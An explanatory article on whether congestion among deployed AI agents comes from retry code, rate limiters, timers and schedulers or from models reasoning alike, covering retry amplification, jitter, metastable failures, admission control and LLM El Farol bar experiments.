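# Retries, rate limits and schedulers as causes of congestion among deployed AI agents

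## What the claim says, and the layers a request passes through

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands, search the web and call services over a network. Many agents call the same model provider, work in repositories on the same code-hosting platform, or run on the same machine. Congestion occurs when their combined requests exceed what a shared service can handle at that moment. Some requests then wait, others fail, and the agents that sent them stall.

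People who study congestion among deployed AI agents disagree about its cause. Some blame the software around the model, meaning the code that resends failed requests, the timers that start jobs, the limits that servers enforce, and the schedulers that share out machines. Others blame the models, arguing that agents with similar models reason alike and so request the same thing at the same time. The disagreement depends on details of how this ordinary software works, which are easiest to understand by following a single request.

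### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug reported as an "issue" on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. The agent needs to read the report.

A task can start with a developer's message, a timer, or an event such as a failed test run. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a two-week sample of 11.7 million model requests from a production platform for general-purpose agents. Users had started 64.2% of the tasks and automation the other 35.8%. Of the automated tasks that recur, 88.3% belonged to groups with a median interval of half an hour or less. The mix varies a lot by product. On GitHub's own cloud agent, according to *AgentLogs* (2026), developers most often start a session by mentioning the agent in a comment on a proposed code change (29.5% of sessions) or by assigning it an issue (18.0%),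 while scheduled runs belong to a leftover category that makes up 0.1%. A timer starts tasks at an interval that someone chose days or months earlier, without any decision by a model.

Software then passes the developer's message to the model, along with a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in effect "fetch issue 4127". The model makes this deliberative choice during the task, and it is the only thing the model selects on the outward path.

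A program called the harness, or scaffolding, has to read that line and act on it. Joshi (2026), who builds one himself, describes its job in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* as a loop: send the model a request, read the reply, carry out the requested actions, send back the results, and repeat until the work is done. The harness also sets a timeout, which limits how long a program waits for an answer before giving up. Giving up does not stop the work at the other end. In one mode of Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second timeout was reported to the model as timed out, but it kept running and held up the agent for 45 seconds. The harness's programmers choose such limits in advance, and a timeout expires without any call to the model.

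Most programs send requests through a client library, which is ready-made code for talking to one service. If a request fails, the library may send it again. This is called a retry, and the pause before it is the backoff. Developers often get this behaviour without writing it. In a test in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), OpenAI's Python library resent failed requests by itself and marked each one with a retry count. The library's retry rules are code paths, meaning behaviour that programmers fixed in advance. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry configurations, all of them static, so none adapted to the state of the service. Those projects are ordinary web services, so the finding is only suggestive for agents.

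An organisation may route its traffic through a gateway, a server between the library and the outside world. *HIVEMIND*, a scheduling gateway for coding agents (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), catches several kinds of error from the model provider, waits, and resends the request. To the agent, the request just takes longer. The gateway's operators set its rules when they install it.

The last layer is the rate limiter, server code that refuses requests above a set rate, such as 50 per minute for each account. A common design is the token bucket, in which an account's allowance refills at a fixed rate up to a cap and every request uses some of it. A client can therefore send a short burst after a quiet spell but cannot keep up a high rate. Language model providers usually limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. The server answers a refused request with the HTTP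 status 429, "too many requests", and sometimes a "retry-after" value that gives the number of seconds to wait. The service's owner sets these rules, and the limiter applies them in the same way whether a model, a timer or a retry loop caused the request.

Joshi points out that a momentary overload, a short rate limit and a used-up weekly allowance can all produce the same 429 status code. The client should wait some seconds after an overload, about a minute after a short limit, and until the stated reset after a used-up allowance. Harnesses commonly tell these cases apart by the wording of the error. In one case he lists, the text "Weekly limit, try again in two days" matches a phrase for short limits, so the code keeps trying.

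A refusal passes back through the same layers in reverse order. The gateway may retry, then the library, then the harness. The error reaches the model as the result of its tool call only if all of them give up or nobody wrote retry code for that path. The model, rather than retry code, then decides whether to try again.

A model's decision to retry can depend heavily on wording. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 24 scenarios in which a tool had hit a rate limit. With the advice "Wait before retrying.", 94% of trials ended without a repair, and the models made 0.37 further tool calls on average. When the message told them to wait a few seconds and named the tool to call again, they recovered in 88% of trials and made 1.42 calls. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found a similar effect for tool calls that time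 out. Where the prompt left the guarantees vague, two of the tested models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. So whoever writes the error text or the prompt has some control over the load, even when the model decides whether to retry.

| Layer | Who fixes the behaviour | When | Does a model decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | A person, or whoever set up the timer or trigger | On the spot, or long before | Only if one agent starts another |
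| Tool call | The model | During the task | Yes |
| Harness | Its programmers, partly the user through settings | Before the task | No, until it hands an error to the model |
| Client library | The library's programmers | At release, or when a developer changes the defaults | No |
| Gateway | The organisation that runs it | At installation | No |
| Rate limiter | The owner of the service | Before the request | No |

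### Counting the load

These layers combine into a simple product:

requests = tasks started × model decisions per task × calls per decision × attempts per call

A "decision" here is one reply from the model, and an "attempt" is one sending of a call, so a call that succeeds the first time has one attempt. The identity holds for any shared service if you count only the calls to that service.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for the middle factors, based on about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. One user request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, with about 1.2 tool calls per model reply. The median request needed only two tool calls, while the top one per cent needed 113 or more. Most of these calls are shell commands, file reads and file edits, and many of them never leave the developer's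 machine. A service such as GitHub therefore often receives well under one call per decision, while the model provider receives exactly one, because every decision takes a call to the model.

Attempts per call can grow much larger than this when more than one layer retries. The request layer of Joshi's harness tries three times, and the loop above it runs for up to six rounds, so one model call can become 18 requests. Joshi considers this a defect, because his rule is that no layer should retry what another layer has already retried. He limits the total with a cap on the rounds and an overall deadline. In a test against an overloaded provider, the harness gave up after about 260 seconds.

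Sorting the factors into code and choice is mostly straightforward:

- Tasks started depends on people and on schedules, with a model involved where an agent launches helpers.
- Decisions per task is largely the model's doing, because the loop goes on for as long as the model keeps asking for tools. Code sets the outer bound, about 100 steps in Joshi's harness, and adds some calls of its own.
- Calls per decision is the model's choice.
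- Attempts per call is code. If an error reaches the model and the model calls the tool again, the identity counts a new decision and not another attempt.

Harnesses seem to add few calls of their own. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers one day of a deployed coding agent, with 35,037 sessions. It counts 3,170 compactions, in which the model condenses a conversation that has grown too long, and 2,684 other auxiliary calls such as safety checks, or about one extra call for every six sessions. But compactions average 176,000 input tokens each (a token is a word fragment, the unit in which providers measure text), so they count more toward a limit on tokens than toward a limit on requests.

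Because the factors in the identity multiply, there is often no unique way to divide the excess load among them. For example, 100 tasks with five decisions each and one attempt per call produce 500 requests. If the models start making ten decisions per task, the load rises to 1,000. If instead the retry code makes three attempts per call, it rises to 1,500. If both happen, it rises to 3,000. Of the 2,500 extra requests, 500 come from the added decisions alone, 1,000 from the retries alone, and 1,000 from the combination. Anyone who claims that code causes most of the excess load has to specify how they divide the 1,000 requests that come from the combination.

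The identity also leaves out time. A service that can handle 3,000 requests spread over an hour may fail if they all arrive within a second. Code can bunch requests together, through timers set to fire on the hour or clients that all wait exactly two seconds before retrying. Models can too, if they respond to the same news in the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that automated tasks were spread more evenly over the day than user-started ones. This is evidence against timers being the main source of daily peaks, but it doesn't show whether many timers fire in the same second.

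### Two strengths of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that code paths cause most of the congestion among deployed agents. Agyemang and colleagues come closest to arguing this, for coding agents that share one account with a model provider. They ran eleven agents at once and lost three to connection errors. They argue that all eleven would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart: "The problem is not capacity—it is coordination." This is a judgement about a single incident, which they did not rerun with staggered starts. In their later experiments, the simulated agents made a fixed series of calls without a language model, and most of them still failed once ten or more shared a limit. This is good evidence that congestion can arise without any choice by a model, but it does not show that most real congestion arises that way, as the strong form claims.

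*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when a model service is overloaded and retries add to the load, investigators who stop at "the agent timed out" blame the wrong component. If they make this mistake regularly, incident records will understate code's role.

The weak form of the claim is that an experiment that leaves out code paths cannot predict this kind of congestion, whatever it shows about models. Accepting this doesn't require knowing who causes most of the load. It is enough that the number of attempts per call rises when a service is in trouble, because the extra attempts add to the overload and lead to more retries. An experiment that fixes attempts at one removes this mechanism. The weak form would fail if retries were so rare or so well spaced that attempts per call stayed close to one during real overloads.

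### The case for the models

Mori and Johnson (2026) present the opposing view in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In their experiments, a few language models repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to use a resource with limited capacity. They worry that the models will apply similar reasoning to the same history, reach the same answer, and all use the resource or all avoid it.

The statistics behind this are simple and rather alarming. If each of N agents sends a request at a given moment with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

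N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 1,000 agents, p = 0.5 and no correlation, the total averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 16. A service with room for 550 is overloaded less than once in 1,000 moments. If ρ rises to just 0.01, the standard deviation becomes 52, and the same service is overloaded about one moment in six if the totals are roughly normal. A correlation too weak to notice between any two agents can therefore overload a large shared service.

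But ρ doesn't depend on what caused the correlation. A thousand clients with the same fixed two-second backoff are correlated in just this way, with no reasoning involved. Mori and Johnson call unpredictability a safety mechanism, and engineers add jitter, a random extra wait, to retries for the same reason. The two cases differ in where the shared signal arrives. In the game, every model sees the latest attendance and answers at once, because the rounds are built that way. Deployed agents have no common rounds, so something must send many of them the same signal at the same moment. When the signal comes from a failing service, it usually reaches the retry code before it reaches any model.

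A direct test would divide a large sample of real agent traffic by layer, both during an overload and on a normal day. No published study appears to do this. The closest is *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026, covering 95.1 million user turns, 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls. It classes 87% of the model calls as initiated by the agent. That label covers every call after the first in a turn, so it does not distinguish calls the model chose to make from calls the surrounding code made automatically.

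Their breakdown of turns shows that in 9.1% of them the agent fell into a loop of failed actions and fresh attempts, with a median of 36 model calls. If the median for each type of turn is treated as its average, these loops would account for about two fifths of all model calls. The failures were problems such as broken builds and missing dependencies, and the model chose what to try next, so this load came from its decisions and supports the models' side of the argument. But the data describe an ordinary week, and the strong claim is about overloads, when attempts per call should be highest. The published counts also do not separate out resends by client libraries.

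Providers could close part of that gap, since a retry count like the one OpenAI's library attaches would let a server tell first attempts from repeats. Outsiders would find it harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that several managed providers expose almost none of the serving data an operator would need to trace a failure to its source.

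## How retries turn a short overload into a long one

Attempts per call is the factor that climbs when a service is already in trouble. It depends on the probability p that an attempt fails and on n, the largest number of attempts that the client's code allows. The client always sends the first attempt. It sends the second only if the first failed, the third only if the first two failed, and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

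1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) = (1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

If one attempt in ten fails and the code allows up to three attempts per call, a call takes 1.11 attempts on average. The average rises to 1.75 if half of the attempts fail, and to three if all of them fail. These averages assume that attempts fail independently and that the failure rate stays constant. Neither is true in an overload, because every retry adds load and makes other calls more likely to fail.

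Retry layers multiply. If the client library, the gateway and the harness each make up to four attempts, one call can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Amazon's engineers give a deeper example in *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library: five services that call one another in a chain, each trying three times, can raise the load on the database at the end 243-fold. These are worst cases, and on an ordinary day the extra layers barely show:

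| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts per call, one layer of four | Attempts per call, three layers of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.94 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Testing software against a service with a 10% failure rate would show no difference between the two designs. Developers also commonly under-test retry code, according to *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024), a study of retry bugs.

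The Amazon Builders' Library generally agrees with Joshi that only one layer should retry, but it acknowledges that a retry at the top of the stack repeats work the lower layers had already finished. In an agent the top layer is the model, so leaving all retries to it would add a model call for every failed tool call.

### Two hundred agents at one limiter

A thundering herd is a group of clients that send requests at the same moment because the same event or timer triggered them. Suppose a timer starts 200 agents at once, and each immediately calls a service whose token bucket holds at most 50 requests and refills at 50 a second. The client code waits 1 second after the first refusal, 2 after the second and 4 after the third.

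| Second | Requests arriving | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The 200 agents send 500 attempts, an average of 2.5 each. The last agents get through at second 7, although the limiter could have served everybody by second 3. If the code allows only three attempts, 50 agents fail outright. The bucket is full at second 2, but no agent calls then, so it has no room for the 50 places it would otherwise gain by second 3. Those places would have been enough for the 50 agents that fail.

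Retries grow faster than the number of agents, because each round clears only 50 agents and all the others try again. Serving 400 agents takes 1,800 attempts. Because the waits double, the last agents arrive at second 127, though all of them could have been served by second 7. Doubling the number of agents from 200 to 400 therefore multiplies the attempts by 3.6 and the delay by 18. The models chose only to make the first call, and the retries followed automatically.

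Clients can synchronize without a common trigger. Google Cloud describes a Google system in which clients checked a service every five minutes, starting at random times. Short outages gradually synchronized them, and after many months most of them polled together, making the peak load easily three times the average. The Amazon Builders' Library reports a similar pattern among customers whose machines send requests once a minute or once a day. These requests bunch in the first few seconds of the minute or just after midnight. It warns that aggregated metrics often hide such spikes.

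### What jitter changes

Jitter spreads out clients that would otherwise retry together by randomising their waits. With "full jitter", each client waits a random time between zero and the delay it would otherwise have used. "Equal jitter" keeps half of that delay fixed and randomises the other half, so that no client retries immediately.

Full jitter only partly helps the herd of 200. The 150 refused agents now return at random times during the first second, but the limiter still has only 50 places in that second. A rough calculation with averages gives about 490 attempts, hardly fewer than before. However, some agents now get through in seconds when the limiter used to be idle. About 180 agents get through by second 3, compared with 150 under fixed waits, and if the code allows only three attempts, roughly 25 agents fail instead of 50.

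The first range of waits is too narrow. The limiter takes three seconds to serve 150 agents, so the waits should spread over three seconds. Nearly every agent would then succeed on its second attempt, and the total would fall to about 360 attempts. But no agent can work out that three seconds is right, because none can see the other 199. Exponential backoff searches for the right range without that information by doubling the range after every failure until it is wide enough.

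The rate limiter is better placed than the agents to spread out retries, because it can count the refusals. If it sends all 150 agents the same retry-after value, they retry together and the overload continues. If it gives each group of 50 a different second, it takes 350 attempts in total to serve every agent.

The best-known evidence for jitter is a simulation by Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. In Brooker (2015), *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, many clients start together and try to update the same database row, and one succeeds in each round. If 100 clients stay in lockstep, they need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts to make 100 updates. Brooker called backoff without jitter "the clear loser" (quoted in Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*). According to tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026), it did so badly that he had to leave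 it off his comparison charts, and full jitter did best on server load and completion time together. The simulation is particularly favorable to jitter because only one client can succeed per round and the number of clients is fixed.

AWS now builds jittered backoff into most of its client libraries, but agents don't always benefit. According to tianpan.co, teams sometimes wrap such a library in a simple retry loop, which brings back the synchronised waits that the library had removed. Jitter on retries also can't prevent the first wave of refusals. In the example, the 150 refusals at second 0 happened before any backoff began, so the only way to prevent them is to stagger the timer that starts the agents. For periodic jobs, Google Cloud advises varying the interval by about 30%, which turns a four-minute interval into a random one between 2.8 and 5.2 minutes.

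### Why waiting cannot cure a lasting overload

Jitter spreads requests over time but doesn't reduce their number. If 1,200 new requests arrive every second at a service that can handle 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 a second however the clients time their retries, and reaches 12,000 after a minute.

In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Brooker argues that over periods longer than clients are willing to wait, backoff is valuable only if it reduces the total work. Whether it does depends on the clients. If a very large number of clients act independently, like the visitors to a popular website, each new one arrives without knowing that others have backed off. In his simulation of that case, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries. Backoff worked well when a limited number of clients each finished one request before starting the next, because a client that waits also postpones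 everything it would have sent afterwards.

Backoff reduces the load from agents that wait for each reply before they act. Suppose 200 agents would each call a service every two seconds, which makes 100 calls a second against a limit of 50. If backoff adds an average of two seconds to each cycle, each agent calls once every four seconds. This cuts the load to 50 calls a second and ends the overload, though the agents work at half speed.

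This relief disappears if something keeps starting new agents. A timer that launches a task every half hour fires even if the last task is stuck in backoff, and so does a trigger attached to each new code change. An agent that sends calls in parallel or starts helpers also stops being a single serial client. As Brooker notes, the number of things working in parallel is what counts, and software that opens a new thread for each call can make that number effectively unlimited. So a retry policy that is enough for a fixed number of agents may be useless when timers keep adding more.

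### Trigger and sustaining effect

Some overloads continue after their cause has ended, even when normal demand is well below capacity. For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second, normally receive 700, and process them in order of arrival. Its clients time out after two seconds, resend immediately, and make up to three attempts.

If the service stops for one second, 700 requests pile up. It then clears 1,000 a second while 700 new ones arrive, so the queue disappears in a little over two seconds, before any client has waited long enough to retry.

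Suppose a service receives 700 new requests a second, and its clients wait two seconds for an answer before retrying, up to two times. If the service stops for three seconds, the clients from the first second will have timed out and resent their requests, so 2,800 requests are waiting when it restarts. It processes the oldest first, though the clients that sent them have stopped waiting. By the time it reaches the newer requests, those have timed out too. Each request is now sent three times, so 2,100 arrive each second. The service runs at full capacity, but its answers arrive too late to be used, and the queue keeps growing even though users still make only 700 new requests a second.

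Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term to the research literature, with simplified versions of failures seen at Facebook. The trigger is the event that starts the overload, here the three-second stop. The sustaining effect is the loop that keeps it going, here the timeouts and retries. Fixing the trigger doesn't end the failure, so engineers who repair whatever broke first may see no improvement.

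*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) works out when this can happen. If retries can multiply the load by at most w, and the service's capacity C doesn't shrink under stress, no trigger can cause metastable failure at a normal load below C / w. In the example, with three attempts, that limit is 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second. A normal load of 700 is what the paper calls vulnerable, meaning the service runs well until a large enough trigger arrives. To recover by cutting traffic alone, its operators would have to turn away more than half of the normal demand for a while.

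Staying in the safe region would mean keeping two thirds of capacity idle, and Huang and colleagues note that operators choose to run in the vulnerable region because it is far more efficient. The outcome then depends on how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. In the example, the service can absorb an amplification of up to 1,000 / 700, or about 1.43. By the formula for three attempts, amplification reaches that level once just under a third of attempts fail.

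The loop also occurs only if failed attempts use up capacity. In the example, the service did full work on requests whose senders had stopped waiting. A rate limiter can avoid this by refusing the excess with a 429, if refusing takes little work. If 2,100 requests arrive each second and the limiter passes 1,000 of them to a healthy service, the service returns 1,000 useful answers. Only 700 of the requests are new, so the backlog shrinks. A burst of 429s at a well-built limiter therefore usually ends by itself, though some agents may run out of attempts first, as in the herd of 200. The loop would return if the limiter counted refused requests against the allowance. Timeouts are more dangerous than 429s, particularly for calls to a language model, which can run for a long time and may keep using the provider's machines after the client has disconnected.

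Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a small example. Their server handles 35 requests per time step and receives 30, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The system recovered from a mild surge, but after a stronger one the number of pending requests grew without bound and useful output collapsed. By a rough calculation, the tipping point is about 140 waiting requests, which is how many the server clears in four steps. Beyond that, each new request goes out at least twice before its answer comes back, and the load jumps from 30 per step to 60.

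They argue that the underlying fault is that each side's attempt to recover disturbs the other, and a poor order of work lets the disturbance outweigh the recovery. They regard the usual explanation, that retries amplify the load, as a description of the symptom. Exponential backoff ended the failure in their model, but they prefer a server that handles first attempts before retries, because it avoids the delays that backoff brings. In the larger example, if the service always handles the 700 first attempts first, it can answer them within a second, and hardly anyone has a reason to retry. However, the server must be able to recognise a retry, for instance by the count that OpenAI's library attaches.

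### Incidents on record

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21, at companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. Including one that they studied from the inside at Twitter, they count 22 failures at 11 organisations. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than 73. They judge that metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade.

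Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect. They kept 11 of the 21 incidents going, according to the text, and the accompanying table marks a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021. There, a planned expansion of capacity triggered a bug that overloaded the network. Connections timed out, clients tried again, and the retries caused more timeouts. The outage lasted more than nine hours. The other sustaining effects included growing queues, servers that failed one after another, and error handling that used more resources than normal work.

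One case supports the idea of a safe region. A database cluster running at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity suffered a severe trigger and heavy amplification, but recovered on its own once the trigger ended.

Huang and colleagues chose incidents partly by looking for work amplification, including retries, so retries were bound to feature heavily in these counts. The counts show what keeps metastable failures going, but not what share of all outages retries cause. Public reports also leave things out, and the researchers mark several cases as merely plausible. All of the incidents predate the wide use of AI agents, but a retry bug figured in GitHub's outages of August 2026, when agents were among the platform's heavy users.

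Later research has mostly tried to predict these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud company, uses queueing models, simulators and emulators to find when a service is vulnerable. It also reports that retries and similar safeguards prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, and that metastable failures are rare. Haeberlen's *Modeling Metastability* (2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates, service rates and retry policies allow a retry storm to sustain itself. In a retry storm, requests that fail because of an overload are sent again, which prolongs the overload.

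### Slowing down: the lesson of 1986

Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known of such states. One had also occurred on the Internet. In October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson and Mike Karels investigated, and Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) concludes that the Berkeley version of TCP was misbehaving. TCP is the software that carries most Internet traffic, and it resends whatever the other end does not acknowledge in time. At least part of the trouble therefore came from code that behaved the same way on every machine running that version, without any user deciding to send more.

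TCP has since relied on additive increase and multiplicative decrease. A sender raises its rate by a fixed small step until it detects congestion, then cuts it by a fraction, typically half. Suppose two agents share a limit of 50 calls a second, one sending 40 and the other 11. They are over the limit, so both halve their rates, to 20 and 5.5. If each then adds one call a second in every round, they pass the limit again after 13 rounds, at 33 and 18.5, and halve again. The gap between them falls from 29 to 14.5 after the first cut and to 7.25 after the second. The increases don't change the gap and each cut halves it, so the agents approach equal shares without communicating. This works only if both react to the same refusals, because a client that never slows down takes the capacity the others give up.

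This method can end a lasting overload where backoff between retries cannot, because it reduces first attempts as well as retries. Brooker says it works for TCP only because there are relatively few senders and slowing them down reduces the work. According to AWS's *Retry behavior* documentation, only the optional "adaptive" mode in its client libraries can delay a first request. AWS recommends that mode for clients that use a single resource, often hit its limits and can tolerate delay. Many coding agents on one account fit that description fairly well.

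A refusal is also a late sign of congestion. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits Brakmo and Peterson with recognizing in 1994 that growing delay reveals congestion before any data is lost. An agent's harness could likewise start fewer calls when replies slow down, without waiting for the first 429.

### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests. Slides from SREcon (2018), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, give 10% of outgoing requests as an example and refer to Google's published chapter on overload. At 10%, a normal load of 700 requests a second can grow to at most 700 / 0.9, or about 778, even if every call fails. That is well below the capacity of 1,000, so retries can no longer keep the failure going. The cap raises the safe load from 333 to 900 requests a second.

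Capping retries at a share of calls leaves a small client with hardly any. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 model calls per user request, so a 10% cap on each agent would allow about one retry per request. The cap works better at a gateway that pools the traffic of many agents, because the few that hit more failures can use retries the others don't need. AWS's libraries use a related scheme in which each retry takes tokens from a bucket and successful requests put tokens back, so retries run out when nothing succeeds.

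A circuit breaker stops all calls to a failing service after a set number of errors, waits for a fixed time, and then lets one request through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends token buckets over circuit breakers, because a breaker gives the system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test and can make recovery much slower.

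Circuit breakers lose much of their effect when each agent has its own. If 200 agents run as separate programs and each breaker opens after five errors, the service receives 1,000 failed requests before all the breakers have opened. If they all wait the same time before testing the service again, 200 test requests arrive together. A single breaker in a shared gateway would need only five errors to open and one request to test the service. "Circuit breaking" can also mean something narrower. In AWS's Java library, it switches off only the retries and the first attempt always goes out, according to the guide *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x*, so it protects against retry storms but not against too many first attempts.

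### Admission control

Admission control holds requests in a queue and lets only a set number be in progress at once. If the queue releases 50 requests a second, the herd of 200 makes 200 attempts, none are refused, and all are served by second 3. Scheduling proxies such as HIVEMIND do this for coding agents.

The right cap on concurrent calls depends on how long requests take. If 20 calls may run at once and each takes ten seconds, two finish every second. If the provider slows down and each call takes 20 seconds, the same cap halves the rate to one a second without any change of settings. This works better than a limit on requests per second, under which calls would continue at the old pace and unfinished ones would pile up.

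Requests also differ in how many resources they use, so Google's *Handling Overload* warns against measuring capacity in queries per second. The problem is acute for language models, where one call may carry a few hundred tokens and the next 176,000, the average size of the compaction calls that Chang and colleagues measured.

A queue can create the same trap as the three-second stop. If the service handles 50 requests a second and clients wait two seconds, any client behind the first 100 in the queue will give up before its turn. The service must refuse requests beyond that point, discard those that have timed out, or get clients to wait longer. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends shedding load, and mentions sending errors to a consistent subset of clients as an option, so that the others still get good service. This suits agents because their tasks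 take many calls. If the service can't serve a quarter of 200 agents, it is better to stop the same 50 throughout than to refuse a random quarter of the calls, which would interrupt nearly every task.

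## Experiments in which language models decide whether to use a crowded resource

Researchers can study the models' own choices by leaving out the surrounding software. In a one-decision game, each model chooses once per round, for instance whether to go or stay, and the experimenters add up the choices. Nothing times out and no library resends anything, so each call is attempted only once. Any overload therefore comes from the models' choices or from the experimenters' rules and prompts.

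### Two games from the 1990s

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the El Farol game in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each week, a fixed group of people decide separately whether to go to the bar, knowing only past attendance. Going is better than staying home if attendance stays below a threshold, which Arthur set at 60% of the group, and worse if it doesn't. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes.

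Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever had been most accurate lately. Attendance hovered around the threshold without settling. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, point out that this result depends on people using different rules. With a single shared rule, attendance would swing in regular cycles or leave seats empty.

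In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced a simplified version of the problem called the minority game. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides every round, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few lookup tables that give a move for every possible record of the last few rounds, and uses the table that would have scored best so far. Players crowd onto one side when many of their tables happen to give the same move.

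People do fairly well in games of this type. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which players decided whether to enter a market with limited capacity. The total number of entrants came close to that capacity, although individual players' choices remained hard to predict.

### Mori and Johnson's 43 runs

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language models play the El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds, with a capacity of one or two. They ran 43 games with 154 agents in total. An agent scores +1 if it goes and attendance is within capacity, or if it stays home and attendance exceeds capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. Staying home when there is room is therefore penalized as much as joining a crowd, whereas in Arthur's bar problem staying home always has the same value.

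The agents receive the number of players, the capacity and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. They are not told that the other players are also models. The prompt tells them to maximise their own total score, and they return a choice, a confidence level and a short reason.

Most prompts also give the agent a personality. The optimist's prompt includes "You expect the bar won't be too crowded", and the risk-averse agent is told to stay at home when in doubt. The other personalities are a contrarian, a pessimist and a trend-follower who expects low attendance to stay low. A neutral agent gets no extra text.

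The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their developers have since released several newer generations, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

In some runs, a wrapper around the model reversed its final answer 15% of the time, so an agent's chance of going always stayed between 15% and 85%. In other runs, the only randomness came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Mori and Johnson found that decisions stayed more random with the reversals than with temperature alone, which is unsurprising because a model can vary its wording and still reach the same answer.

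The table shows how often attendance exceeded capacity. The last column, calculated here for comparison, gives the probability with which each agent would have to attend, independently of the others, to produce the same figure.

| Players | Overloaded rounds | Matching request rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Four agents, capacity two** | | |
| Larger models | 72.5% | 0.74 |
| Smaller models | 53.8% | 0.64 |
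| Coin flips matched to capacity | 31.25% | 0.50 |
| **Three agents, capacity one** | | |
| All optimists | 89% | 0.79 |
| All trend-followers | 81% | 0.72 |
| All contrarians | 70% | 0.64 |
| All risk-averse | 25% | 0.33 |
| Coin flips matched to capacity | 25.9% | 0.33 |

"Matched to capacity" means each of N agents uses the resource with probability C/N, where C is the resource's capacity, so on average C agents use it. Mori and Johnson conclude that larger models overload the resource more often than smaller ones, and that both do worse than chance.

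They also warn that the runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personalities and the source of randomness together. The gap between larger and smaller models could therefore come from the other settings. They give no confidence intervals for the comparison, and they ran the single-personality populations only on larger models. The risk-averse agents' apparent advantage over coin flips could easily be due to chance over 100 rounds.

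A sentence or two in the prompt produced the spread from 25% to 89%, which is much wider than the gap between model sizes.

### High demand or synchronised demand

Mori and Johnson blame the overloads mainly on models that reason alike and so act together. A simpler explanation is that the models asked too often. If four agents each go independently with probability p, at least three of them go in a share

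4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 4p³ − 3p⁴

of rounds. This reaches 72.5% at p ≈ 0.74 and 53.8% at p ≈ 0.64. A moderate difference in eagerness would account for both figures without any synchrony.

The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, which synchrony alone can't explain. An overloaded round has at least three requests, so average demand was at least 3 × 0.725 ≈ 2.2, above the capacity of two. The variance formula that Mori and Johnson use to show how correlation causes overload assumes that average demand equals capacity, in which case at most two thirds of rounds can be overloaded. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is below that maximum, so synchronised agents whose average demand equalled capacity could have produced it.

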